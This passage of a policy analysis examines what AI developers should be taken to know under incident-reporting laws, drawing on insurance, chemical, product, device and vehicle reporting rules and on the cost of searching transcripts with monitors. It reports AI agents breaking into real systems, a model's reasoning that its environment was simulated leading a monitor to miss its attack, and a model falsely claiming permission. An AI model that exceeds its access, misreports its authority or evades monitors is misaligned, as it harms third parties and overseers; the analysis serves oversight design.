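| The unread flag from day 1 | Ought to know, if a reasonable search includes reading alerts | Ought to know, if the head of safety could readily open it |
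| What the evaluator's engineer knew from day 3 | Ought to know, if it was available and reasonable to ask for | Only if the evaluator was the developer's agent and she should have passed it on |
| The transcript stored by the cloud provider | Ought to know, if it was available and reasonable to read | Only if the developer is treated as holding it and the head of safety could readily get it |
| Results of tests that nobody ran | Not covered | Not covered |

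The last row follows from the word "information". Both standards cover what somebody already knows or holds, so neither requires a company to create new information by running tests.

### Deliberately not enquiring

Section 6 covers wilful blindness: a person's knowledge includes anything they suspected and would have known if they had not deliberately refrained from confirming it or asking about it. The Law Commissions quote a judge's comparison with Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew he would see.

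This wording is broader than the American test in *Global-Tech*. It can cover someone who suspects a fact without believing it highly probable, and refraining from asking is enough. A head of safety who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a break-in, and didn't check the logs for that reason, might well count as knowing about it, though a court could require something firmer than a vague worry. But negligently failing to learn the truth does not count as knowing it, a point for which the Law Commissions cite another judge, Lord Denning.

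Because a company also has to search, section 6 matters less in deciding whether it should have disclosed something than it would if the duty covered only what the company actually knew. But a deliberate failure to enquire could still affect the remedy.

### Remedies that depend on fault and effect

Before the Act, an insurer's only remedy for a failure to disclose was to treat the contract as if it had never existed and refuse every claim. Under section 8, the insurer must now show that it would have refused the contract, or agreed only to different terms, if the business had made a fair presentation. Schedule 1 to the *Insurance Act 2015* then sets the remedy:

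- If the business knew that it was breaching its duty, or did not care, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premiums.
- If the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless but the insurer would not have offered cover at all, it can refuse all claims but must return the premiums.
- If the insurer would have offered cover on other terms, those terms apply.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion.

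The proportion is the premium charged divided by the premium the insurer would have charged. In the example in the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000. It therefore has to pay only two-thirds of the claim, or £600,000 on a loss of £900,000.

### The director of the *Win Win*

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Win Win* notes that few cases under the Act have gone to judgment. The most useful one on knowledge is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Delos Shipholding SA & Ors v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE* (2025). The law firm Duncan Cotterill's *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation* describes it as the first detailed appellate treatment of the subject. The decision is also likely to matter in New Zealand, where a 2024 statute borrows heavily from the British Act.

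In February 2019 the Indonesian navy detained the *Win Win*, a bulk carrier owned by Delos, for anchoring in Indonesian waters without permission. After six months, the ship counted as a total loss under the policy, worth $37.5 million. The insurers refused to pay, partly because nobody had told them that Delos's only director, a Greek lawyer called Evangelos Bairactaris, was facing criminal charges. Greek prosecutors had accused him in March 2018, three months before the policy was renewed, of belonging to an organised crime group involved in drug trafficking. He denied the charges, and the appeal judges heard that the case had since been dropped.

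7KBW's *Commercial Court's latest decision on the marine war risk peril of detention*, by the barristers' chambers that represented the shipowners, reports that the High Court held in 2024 that Delos did not know about the charges, although Bairactaris did. Bairactaris was also the company's president, secretary and treasurer, but he was not part of senior management because he made no decisions of his own. He signed documents on the instructions of the Moundreas family, which controlled the shipping group to which Delos belonged.

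The Court of Appeal called that conclusion "inevitable". A director will usually count as senior management, but only because directors usually make decisions. Delos's senior managers included at least two members of the Moundreas family, who gave Bairactaris his instructions. Neither they nor the group's insurance manager knew about the charges. Under a similar AI law, a figurehead's knowledge would not count, but a powerful research chief would be senior management even if the developer withheld the title.

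The insurers also argued that the group ought to have known. At trial, they said that it should have checked regularly that Bairactaris was fit to be a director and should have asked whether he was facing criminal proceedings. The judge thought this unnecessary for a respected lawyer whom the group had trusted for years. On appeal, the insurers argued only that someone should have asked whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk. The appeal judges accepted the trial judge's view that this would reasonably have seemed pointless, because Bairactaris had no role in operating or insuring the ship.

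The trial judge found that Bairactaris would have disclosed the charges if asked directly about criminal proceedings, but that he might not have mentioned them in answer to a general question. A company is therefore taken to know what a short question would have revealed only if it had good reason to ask that question. OpenAI had a much better reason to examine its own records in July 2026, since its staff had already caught AI agents reaching the internet without permission.

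The Court of Appeal also thought it relevant that there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked their directors such questions. This reasoning could be a problem for AI laws because there are only a few frontier developers, and if none of them reviewed the records of its research runs, each could cite the others' practice in its defence. However, the court said that the test is objective, so common practice would be evidence of what is reasonable but would not settle the matter. A regulator could also publish its own protocol before a weak practice took hold.

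The Court of Appeal has left open whether a company is taken to know a fact if it made every reasonable enquiry but missed the fact because an employee lied or a tool failed. On a literal reading of section 4(6), the company might still be taken to know, because the search "should reasonably" have revealed the fact. The court suggested that this could be unfair. The answer would matter a great deal to AI developers, because OpenAI's monitors detected some incidents in 2026 but rated them too low. On the literal reading, a developer with good monitors would be taken to know about an incident that they should have caught, while on the other reading it would not, provided that its search as a whole was reasonable.

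In a more recent case, the High Court allowed the insurer to avoid the policy. Solicitors Journal's *Cometsambre v Lloyd's* reports that a Belgian scrap metal dealer claimed for a serious fire aboard a chartered ship in June 2022. According to HFW's *Insurance Act 2015 underwriters succeed on fair presentation defence*, the insurer objected that the dealer had not disclosed five earlier fires, three on ships and two on the quayside. CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy for failure to disclose* notes that the judgment addresses whether incidents that led to no claim can be material. The case is more helpful on the importance of near misses than on how hard a company must search for them.

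### How far the model fits AI disclosure

An AI law could easily use the same structure, with a short list of people whose knowledge counts directly and a search that covers everyone and everything else within reach. This would remove the uncertainty about whose knowledge counts under the American laws and the EU Code. OpenAI's leaders did not know about its AI agents' message board before the July attack, but under the Act's approach the company would probably have been taken to know, because asking the responders what they had found on 27 June was an obvious enquiry.

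The Act's timing is harder to apply to AI developers. A business has to search only before it enters into, renews or changes an insurance contract. If prosecutors had charged Bairactaris in August 2018, the Act would not have required Delos to find out until the next renewal. AI incidents can happen on any day, and reporting deadlines are as short as 24 hours, so an AI law would also need to specify how often a developer must search. In the hypothetical case, a developer that ought to read its alerts every two days would be taken to know about the break-in by day 3, but one that ought to read them monthly might have until about day 30.

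Insurers also have more control than AI regulators over what they are told. They can ask questions before taking on a risk, and refuse it if they dislike the answers. Their questions can narrow the duty to disclose, because a business need not disclose information if the insurer has waived its disclosure. Covington's *Insurance recovery UK EMEA case law snapshot 2025* (2026) describes *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, in which the High Court had to interpret an insurer's questions about insolvency and decide whether they had this effect. An AI regulator may be able to demand information, but it will often not know there is anything to ask about. Its forms should make clear that answering the listed questions does not end the developer's duty to disclose.

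The remedies fit AI disclosure less well. Reducing an insurance payment in proportion to the underpaid premium works because the dispute is between two parties over money. A developer that fails to report a break-in may harm strangers who have no contract with it, and no premium measures their loss. An AI law could still copy insurance law's distinction between deliberate and honest failures when setting penalties.

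An AI safety disclosure law should probably not copy insurance law's requirement to prove what the recipient would have done with the information. In *Delos*, the trial judge found that the insurers would have insisted on replacing Bairactaris and the owners would have agreed, so the insurers had no remedy. The Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point, but found the insurers' objections to this reasoning persuasive. A regulator would have to speculate even more to prove how it would have responded to a report it never received.

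Like constructive knowledge in the earlier worked example, the Act does not penalise a failure to search when there was nothing material to find. This weakness is tolerable in insurance because an insurer facing a large claim has a reason to investigate and could save money by doing so. An incident like the Medicare breach produces no claim to prompt an investigation, so an AI law would still need a separate duty to search.

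## What must manufacturers find out before they report a danger?

British insurance law requires a business to search for information before it buys or renews a policy. But American safety regulators, like the AI authorities, need to hear about dangers as they arise. Since the 1970s, Congress and federal agencies have written reporting duties for chemicals, household products, medical devices, online platforms and automated vehicles, each with a different standard of knowledge.

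### Online platforms need not look

Online providers such as Google and Meta must report apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A (*Reporting requirements of providers*), the duty begins when a provider obtains "actual knowledge of any facts or circumstances" that reveal an apparent violation. This standard is narrower than any in the AI laws, because providers need not monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. Providers can be fined only for a knowing and wilful failure to report, with a maximum of $850,000 for a large provider's first failure.

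In 2024, Congress raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report, previously $150,000, and extended the duty to child sex trafficking and enticement. The amendment history in the U.S. Code shows that neither those amendments nor another in December 2025 changed the wording about knowledge and searching.

The section presents its rule against compulsory monitoring as a protection of privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) gives a constitutional reason for it as well. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and ordinarily requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. It restrains only the government, so a provider that chooses to scan its users' files needs no warrant. But if a provider acts as an "instrument or agent" of the government, as it might if a law ordered it to search, the Amendment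 applies to its search too, and a court may exclude the results from the trial of the person who uploaded the files.

Government pressure can have this effect even without an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to private railways that tested employees for drugs and alcohol, although the federal rules only authorised and encouraged the tests. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable. In *United States v. Stevenson*, the Eighth Circuit held that a duty to report is not enough by itself, and that AOL did not become a government agent by choosing to scan its network. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs* reports a similar ruling about the messaging service Kik, even though the court regarded NCMEC as a governmental entity.

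A ban on wilful blindness requires much less than a duty to search reasonably, but it may raise the same question. Park (2025) examines the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require providers to report drug crimes and prohibit them from deliberately blinding themselves to violations. Park argues that the bill would give providers an incentive to run large automated searches.

The constitutional worry has little force when a developer searches the records of its own tests. A transcript of an AI agent working alone in a test environment rarely contains anything a member of the public expects to keep private, and the report goes to a safety authority, not to a prosecutor pursuing a customer. The developer could object on its own behalf, but banks and chemical companies have long had to keep and report records. This conclusion is an inference from the courts' reasoning in the platform cases,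 which do not decide the point.

A law that required developers to read customers' conversations for signs of cyberattacks could put prosecutions at risk, though not the developers' reports to Cal OES. If a developer passed a suspect's name to the police, the suspect could argue that the developer had searched on the government's behalf. The developer's terms of service might not defeat that argument. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) explains that, in *United States v. Lowers*, the court applied the Fourth Amendment to government access even where users had agreed to scanning. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by limiting the compulsory search to tests, training and the developer's internal use. Such a search would still have covered the records in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

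### Chemicals: information a company "obtains"

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Like the "learning facts" trigger in New York and Illinois, this is an objective test of what the information shows.

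EPA's *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA* still directs companies to *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk* (2003), which interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days for most information. The 2003 document treats a company as having obtained whatever "any officer or employee capable of appreciating the significance" of the information has obtained. A study would therefore count once a junior toxicologist had read it, but might not if only a clerk had filed it. The company is also responsible for finding out what its agents have obtained.

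The verb "obtains" suggests that the company must actually have the information. A note in EPA's guidance also covers information that "a prudent person similarly situated could reasonably be expected to possess" or know. This is constructive knowledge, which the statute does not mention. EPA acknowledges that the guidance is not binding, so a company could dispute the note in court. California's Attorney General would face the same objection if he argued that the word "discovering" in SB 53 requires a reasonable search.

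The guidance also gives employees a strong reason to pass information upwards. Employees who can appreciate the information's significance must report it to EPA themselves, unless the company sets up and publicises an internal procedure that meets certain conditions. The procedure must name the official who receives employees' reports, and the company must tell each employee in writing whether it has informed EPA. If it has not, it must remind the employee of their right to go to EPA directly. Under a similar AI rule, the responders who found AI agents exchanging messages on 27 June could have protected themselves by sending a written account to a named official at OpenAI.

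Other EPA rules expressly adopt constructive knowledge. Companies that file periodic reports on the chemicals they make must give information "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them. EPA's regulations define this as everything in the company's possession or control, plus what a reasonable person in its position might be expected to possess, control or know. When EPA applied the standard in 2023 to PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, it said that companies should enquire throughout the organisation, not only among managers, and might have to ask suppliers for missing information. It did not require new tests.

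That search is easier to define than a search for AI incidents, because the reporting form lists the facts to look for, such as how much of a chemical the company made and what its customers used it for. Someone reading a developer's logs does not know in advance what an incident will look like.

### A fixed price for old studies

In 1991, the EPA tried to get chemical companies to search their files for studies they should already have reported. Enforcement cases had led it to suspect that some companies were wrongly explaining away evidence of serious harm. Companies replied that very high penalties for late reports discouraged them from auditing old studies, an incentive economists also describe in theory.

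EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies fixed penalties for studies they submitted late. A company that joined would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, it had to accept that each late submission was a violation and would count against it if it broke the reporting rule again. EPA also said it intended to pursue companies that did not join.

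Penalties reached the $1 million cap at 67 human studies or 167 others, and further studies added nothing to the total, so a company with many unreported studies had little reason to stop looking. SB 53 penalises each violation separately and sets no overall limit, so a developer that keeps finding incidents in a review of its past activity would have an incentive to stop looking.

Companies originally had until 29 October 1991 to finish. In April, EPA changed the terms so that those with large volumes of records could ask for more time, and urged them to send in studies as they identified them. A second phase, on environmental contamination, never took place. EPA was revising its guidance on reportable contamination and concluded that the new version should apply only to the future, so there was little point in auditing old files against it. The programme ended in 1996.

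EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a later audit on similar terms. After a 1998 complaint that it had failed to notify EPA of a new chemical, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its other facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. It then submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which, in EPA's view, would otherwise have led to a million-dollar enforcement action. This is good evidence that a large company can overlook reportable information it already holds. It does not show how common the problem is, since Hewlett-Packard searched only because EPA had caught it breaking another rule.

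### DuPont and PFOA

The most expensive section 8(e) case until then involved information that EPA said the company had held for decades. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle charges about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any federal environmental statute. WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reported that seven of the eight counts alleged breaches of section 8(e).

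EPA said that DuPont had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981. A company spokesperson replied that DuPont had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont did not admit liability. The settlement therefore leaves open whether DuPont's interpretation was reasonable.

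A duty to search would have added little here, because the dispute was about whether DuPont had to report information it already had. The wording of what triggered the reporting deadline mattered much more. If the deadline had started only when the company itself determined that a substantial risk existed, as in the version of New York's AI law that Governor Hochul first agreed to, DuPont could have argued that it had never determined this.

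The case also shows that an authority may need access to a company's records whichever standard applies. EPA obtained the information behind four of the eight counts only after it began its action against DuPont. Cal OES could be in a similar position if a developer reads a transcript, decides the event is not a critical safety incident and tells nobody.

### Consumer products: fixed periods to pass on and investigate

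Consumer product law, like section 8(e), uses the verb "obtains". A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Unlike EPA, the Commission explains constructive knowledge in its regulations, at 16 CFR 1115.11.

Under that section, the Commission treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true. If a toy maker receives three letters about a wheel coming off and files them unread, the Commission treats it as knowing what an examination of the wheel would have revealed.

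Section 1115.14 sets time limits for these steps. Information should normally reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days of reaching an employee who can appreciate its significance. The firm may take up to ten working days to investigate, or longer if it can show this is reasonable. When the period ends, the Commission assumes the firm has the information a diligent investigation would have produced. The firm must report within 24 hours of having reportable information, and it may not use the investigation period to delay if that information is clear at the start.

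These limits address two causes of delay in the AI incidents of 2026: slow communication inside the company and long deliberation. The limits are generous, though. If OpenAI had used both periods in full after finding the Medicare breach, its report would have been due by 2 September, only eight days before it e-mailed the Australian government.

The duty to check complaints could have a larger effect. In one version of the hypothetical case, an employee reads a stranger's complaint about an intruder by day 10, but does not know that the developer's model is responsible. Under the Commission's approach, the complaint would start an investigation, and the developer would be taken to know whatever a diligent investigator would have found. If the complaint gave the address the intruder used, checking it against the developer's own traffic logs would probably be enough to show that the model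 was responsible.

### Medical devices: finding out by testing

Medical device manufacturers must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 calendar days. The period starts when any employee becomes aware of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a reportable event. This trigger is narrower than the one for consumer products, because an unread complaint does not start the deadline.

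The manufacturer's duty to find things out is much wider once it is aware of an event. Its report must contain everything "reasonably known" to it, which 21 CFR 803.50(b) defines to include:

- information in its possession;
- information it could get by contacting the hospital, importer or other person who first reported the event;
- information it could get by analysing, testing or otherwise evaluating the device.

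The manufacturer must also investigate the cause of each event. If its report is incomplete, it has to explain why and describe what it did to get the missing information.

Unlike the Insurance Act and EPA's standard, the third item covers information that does not exist yet. The device rule limits this duty by tying it to a particular event. If an insulin pump has delivered a fatal dose, its manufacturer knows which pump to examine and which fault to look for.

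A developer could investigate an incident in a similar way. In the hypothetical case, after learning of the break-in on day 20, it would get the transcript from the cloud provider, question the evaluator's engineer and rerun the task to see whether the model broke out again. Rerunning the task would be less conclusive than examining a pump, because a model can behave differently each time. An AI rule might therefore have to specify a number of repetitions, or at least require the developer to report how many it ran.

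Under the device rule, OpenAI would not have learned of the Medicare breach any earlier, because nobody at the company was aware of anything to investigate. The FDA relies on separate quality rules to make sure that warnings reach someone. These rules require manufacturers to record and review complaints. SB 53 similarly separates the deadline for reporting an incident from the framework for identifying incidents, but it lets each developer write its own framework, while the FDA sets the minimum for complaint handling.

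### Automated vehicles: unverified reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver-assistance systems. The current version of its order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from April 2025. The Department of Transportation still treated it as the version in force in a 2026 paperwork filing.

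A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an air bag. The five days start when the company has "notice", which means it has received information "from any internal or external source and in any form". The order's examples include vehicle data, test reports, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, and a spoken remark also counts. So do alleged facts, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts".

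Under this definition, it would hardly matter that the engineer in the hypothetical case heard about the break-in from a friend at a wedding. The definition might also cover the monitor's flag on day 1, because the flag is electronic information from an internal source and the order refers to what a company has received, whether or not anyone has read it. A developer would reply that a bare alert does not contain facts "sufficient to meet the definition" of an incident. That reply would be persuasive if the flag contained only a severity score, but weak if it included the command the model used to enter the server.

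The order covers more than actual knowledge, but it does not require a company to look for crashes it has received no information about. Likewise, the transcript on the cloud provider's server would not give the developer notice until the developer received a copy or description of it. Companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically will therefore have notice of more crashes than companies that rely on customers' complaints. A high number of reports may reflect good monitoring, and comparing companies by their totals could penalise those that collect the most data.

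The order makes fast reporting manageable by letting a company submit what it has when the report is due and update it later. NHTSA has also relaxed the deadlines over time while keeping the wide definition of notice. The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and used the same wording about unverified facts, which is quoted in Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). The 2023 version introduced a five-day period for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). The 2025 version gives five days for the most serious crashes too.

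NHTSA found that companies had made basic errors in their reports, classifying driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the data. The wide definition of notice probably did not cause these errors, because a company does not rely on rumours to know what equipment its own cars have. The errors suggest that an AI authority would need staff to check and correct incident reports even if developers knew all the facts when they reported.

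### How the rules would treat the hypothetical case

The table applies each rule to the break-in on day 0, as if the rule covered AI incidents. It assumes that what the engineer knew on day 20 counts as the developer's knowledge. It also assumes that a careful developer would have read the flag by day 6, and that reading it, followed by any investigation the rule allows, would have revealed the incident.

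| Rule | Start of the reporting period | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Online platforms, "actual knowledge" | Day 20 | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Chemicals, "obtains" | Day 20 on the statute's wording; day 6 under the note in EPA's guidance | Day 50 or day 36 |
| Consumer products, what a reasonable firm would know | Day 6 | About day 28, if the developer uses both periods in full |
| Medical devices, any employee "aware" | Day 20 | Day 50 |
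| Automated vehicles, "notice" | Day 1 if an unread flag counts as information received; otherwise day 20 | Day 6 or day 25 |

A wider standard of knowledge does not always produce an earlier report. The consumer product rule treats the developer as knowing of the incident two weeks before anyone there does, yet its report is due on day 28, while New York's law would require one on day 23. A legislature that wants early warning therefore has to choose the standard and the deadline together. It could also copy the vehicle order and require a short first report that the developer may correct.

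None of these rules requires a company to search all its records for dangers. The consumer product and device rules require enquiries mainly after a complaint or an injury, and the 1991 audit, which did cover whole archives, was voluntary. A duty on developers to review transcripts that nobody had complained about would go further than most of these precedents. The argument for such a duty is that injured patients and owners of broken toys often complain, whereas nobody complained about the Medicare breach.

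These rules have produced little evidence that a constructive-knowledge standard makes companies find more dangers. EPA has received over 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, but that total is hard to interpret without knowing how many reportable studies stayed in companies' files. The penalties in the 1991 programme and the DuPont case were for information the companies already had, so neither tested whether EPA could penalise a company for something it only ought to have known. A useful test would compare similar companies before and after a regulator changed the standard of knowledge but not the deadline. NHTSA's amendments don't allow that comparison because they kept the same standard and changed the deadline.

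## What would a reasonable search of a developer's own records involve?

Whether developers could reasonably review transcripts that nobody has complained about depends on how many records they hold and how well software can sort them before people read them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about their searches to give a rough idea of both.

### What there is to search

Transcripts make up most of the material to search. In September, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million of them for break-ins by its Claude models. They included records of tests, training and the work of subagents, AI agents that carry out part of another agent's task. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate collection of exchanges between Claude and roughly 50,000 people on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human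 feedback.

| Record | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of tests, training and staff use | What a model did and the reasoning it wrote down | Volume |
| Transcripts of public use | Misuse by customers, or a model exceeding its instructions | Users' privacy |
| Monitor flags | Transcripts that deserve a closer look | Most flags are false |
| Evaluation results | Scores too good to be honest | A high score may have an innocent explanation |
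| Security logs | Unexpected traffic, logins and new accounts | They show the activity but not its purpose |
| Staff messages | What employees noticed and whom they told | Messages are informal, and some are confidential legal advice |
| Complaints and tips | Harm that the developer's own tools missed | Few people can tell which model was involved |

These records are more useful in combination. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, had never been solved by any model. If a model gave the right answer to one of them, the developer would have good reason to check whether it had found the answer outside the test. The alert of 27 June, one of the warning signs Axios reported, was about a port sweep, which is a check of a network for open entry points, and responders still had to connect it to ExploitGym.

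Developers receive far fewer tips than flags, but a single tip can matter a great deal. Outsiders can report security problems to Anthropic through several channels. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, although the access had been open for several weeks.

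It is unclear how much of this material is read by monitors. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, but it did not say in its August report how close it had come. At Anthropic, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the system from recording flags.

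### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a developer holds ten million transcripts, 20 of which contain reportable events, and a person needs five minutes to check each transcript.

A random sample of 100,000 transcripts covers 1% of the total, so it has a 99% chance of leaving out any given event. The chance of leaving out all 20 is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. Reading the sample would take the developer more than 8,000 hours, with only about an 18% chance that it includes even one event.

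A monitor does much better. If it catches 90% of the events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other transcripts, it produces 18 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. A second screen that keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones leaves about 16 true flags and 200 false ones.

| Method | Transcripts that people read | Hours of reading | Events found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10,000,000 | 833,000 | 20 |
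| Random sample | 100,000 | 8,333 | 0.2 |
| Monitor | 10,018 | 835 | 18 |
| Monitor and second screen | 216 | 18 | 16 |

The last row assumes that the two screens' errors are independent. If the screens share a weakness, the second will keep many of the harmless transcripts that the first wrongly flagged. If it kept 20% of those false flags instead of 2%, people would have to read about 2,000 transcripts, which would take 168 hours.

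A developer could instead have people read anything that either of two monitors flags. If each monitor catches 90% of events and their misses are independent, together they would miss only 1%. If both miss the same events, they would still miss 10%, and the second monitor would add only false alarms.

Five minutes per transcript is also optimistic. The test runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one contained more than 2,000 actions. A reviewer might check the passage that triggered a flag in five minutes, but could not read a whole transcript of that length in that time. At half an hour each, the monitor's flags would take about 5,000 hours to check, and the 216 left after the second screen would take 108 hours.

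### How accurate real monitors are

Anthropic tested one of its monitors on three of the break-ins by its models and concluded that it would have caught two, though three cases are too few to estimate a catch rate. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

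Removing the reasoning would not always help. The third break-in involved an unreleased research model, and the monitor flagged it only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A developer would have to run this monitor both with and without the reasoning to have a good chance of catching all three break-ins.

A monitor can also catch nearly everything by flagging too much. Anthropic's cyber misuse filters would have flagged all three break-ins, but they flag offensive security exercises in general. Anthropic does not use them in its cyber tests because they would flag so much of the intended activity.

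The search of the human-feedback platforms produced far fewer flags. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written in the 133 million exchanges, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if every flag was false, the rate of false flags would be about nine per million exchanges, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the worked example. The comparison is loose because one transcript can contain many exchanges, and the low number of flags could also mean the model missed a lot.

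The number of transcripts a search flags depends heavily on what the developer looks for. When Anthropic searched its training records for mild cases of a model arguing its way around a rule, it flagged about 2% to 4% of episodes. At 2%, a search of ten million transcripts would flag 200,000, which would take nearly 17,000 hours to read at about five minutes each. A legal duty to search therefore needs to define fairly narrowly what developers must look for.

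### Is an unread flag knowledge?

The case for treating a flag as knowledge is that the developer built the monitor to learn about such events. The developer chose what the monitor looks for, and may cite it when assuring a regulator that it supervises its models. Its software may also act on a flag before anyone reads it. OpenAI, for example, is working on a system to end tests automatically if staff do not respond to an alert. If a developer's software ended a test because of a break-in, the developer could hardly claim to know nothing about the break-in.

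The case against treating every flag as knowledge is that most flags are false. In the worked example, only about one in 557 of the monitor's flags is true, and one in 13 after the second screen. At those odds, an employee who read only the flag still wouldn't know that an event had occurred, so it would be strange to say the company knew because of a flag nobody read. Treating every flag as knowledge would also start about 10,000 reporting deadlines for 18 events. A developer could avoid most of those deadlines by making its monitor less sensitive or switching it off.

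A more sensible middle position is that a flag should create a duty to check within a set time. After that, the law would treat the developer as knowing whatever a competent check would have shown. American consumer product law already handles complaints in much this way.

The time limit could depend on how serious the flag is. A legal limit of a few hours seems realistic for severe alerts, given OpenAI's own 30-minute rule for them. For ordinary flags, staffing matters more. If the ten million transcripts were one month's output, checking the monitor's flags would take about five full-time reviewers. The second screen would reduce that to two or three days' work for one person.

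A second screen complicates this rule because it dismisses about 9,800 flags that nobody reads, and on average about two of them point to real events. If dismissal by software always counted as a check, a developer could meet its duty with a screen that dismissed nearly everything. The law could count these dismissals as checks only where the developer has measured how often the screen dismisses real events.

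A reviewer who reads a flag carefully but wrongly dismisses it has met the duty to check. Penalising the developer for that mistake would discourage it from recording why it dismisses flags. In *Delos*, the Court of Appeal left open whether the developer in such a case should still be taken to know of the event.

### When only an AI agent has noticed

An AI agent can record a fact that nobody at the developer knows. During its break-in, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found 433 users of an app and called them real. The unreleased research model also eventually wrote that its target was real, and it stopped its attack. If an employee had written either note, the developer would probably have known about the break-in then.

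The law of attribution concerns what people know, so the ordinary rules treat an AI agent's note as a record that somebody could read, not as knowledge. If notes by the AI agent that causes an incident counted as the developer's knowledge, the developer would, oddly, know about almost every incident as it happened. OpenAI, for instance, would have known about the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, since hundreds of its AI agents were taking part. A legislature that wants deadlines to run from the event should say so instead of stretching the meaning of "know".

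The argument for attribution is stronger when a developer assigns an AI agent to look for incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes model evaluation and safety research among the sensitive tasks that developers give to models they use internally. A human reviewer's conclusion that a transcript showed a break-in would usually count as the developer's knowledge. Under a rule based on actual knowledge, the same conclusion would not count if an AI agent recorded it in a file that nobody opened, so the developer could reduce what it is taken to know by automating the review.

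What an AI agent writes about an incident can be unreliable. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript and asked the model whether it had permission to access the system. It said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. In July, Anthropic had explained the break-ins by saying that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the models had written.

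It therefore seems best to treat a reviewing AI agent's conclusion as a serious flag that a person must check sooner than an ordinary one. A remark in the middle of a 2,000-action transcript should count as known to the developer only if a reasonable search would have found it. Developers could also instruct their reviewing AI agents to send any suspected incident to a named employee, which would take little effort.

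### How cheaper review raises the standard

A precaution that was once too expensive can become reasonable when its price falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer costs $100 an hour and AI review costs one cent per transcript. Having people read all ten million transcripts would cost about $83 million, or more than $4 million for each event found. Having AI read them all and people check its 10,018 flags would cost about $184,000, or about $10,000 for each of the 18 events. A court could easily excuse a developer for not having people read every transcript, but would have much less reason to excuse it for not using AI review with human checks.

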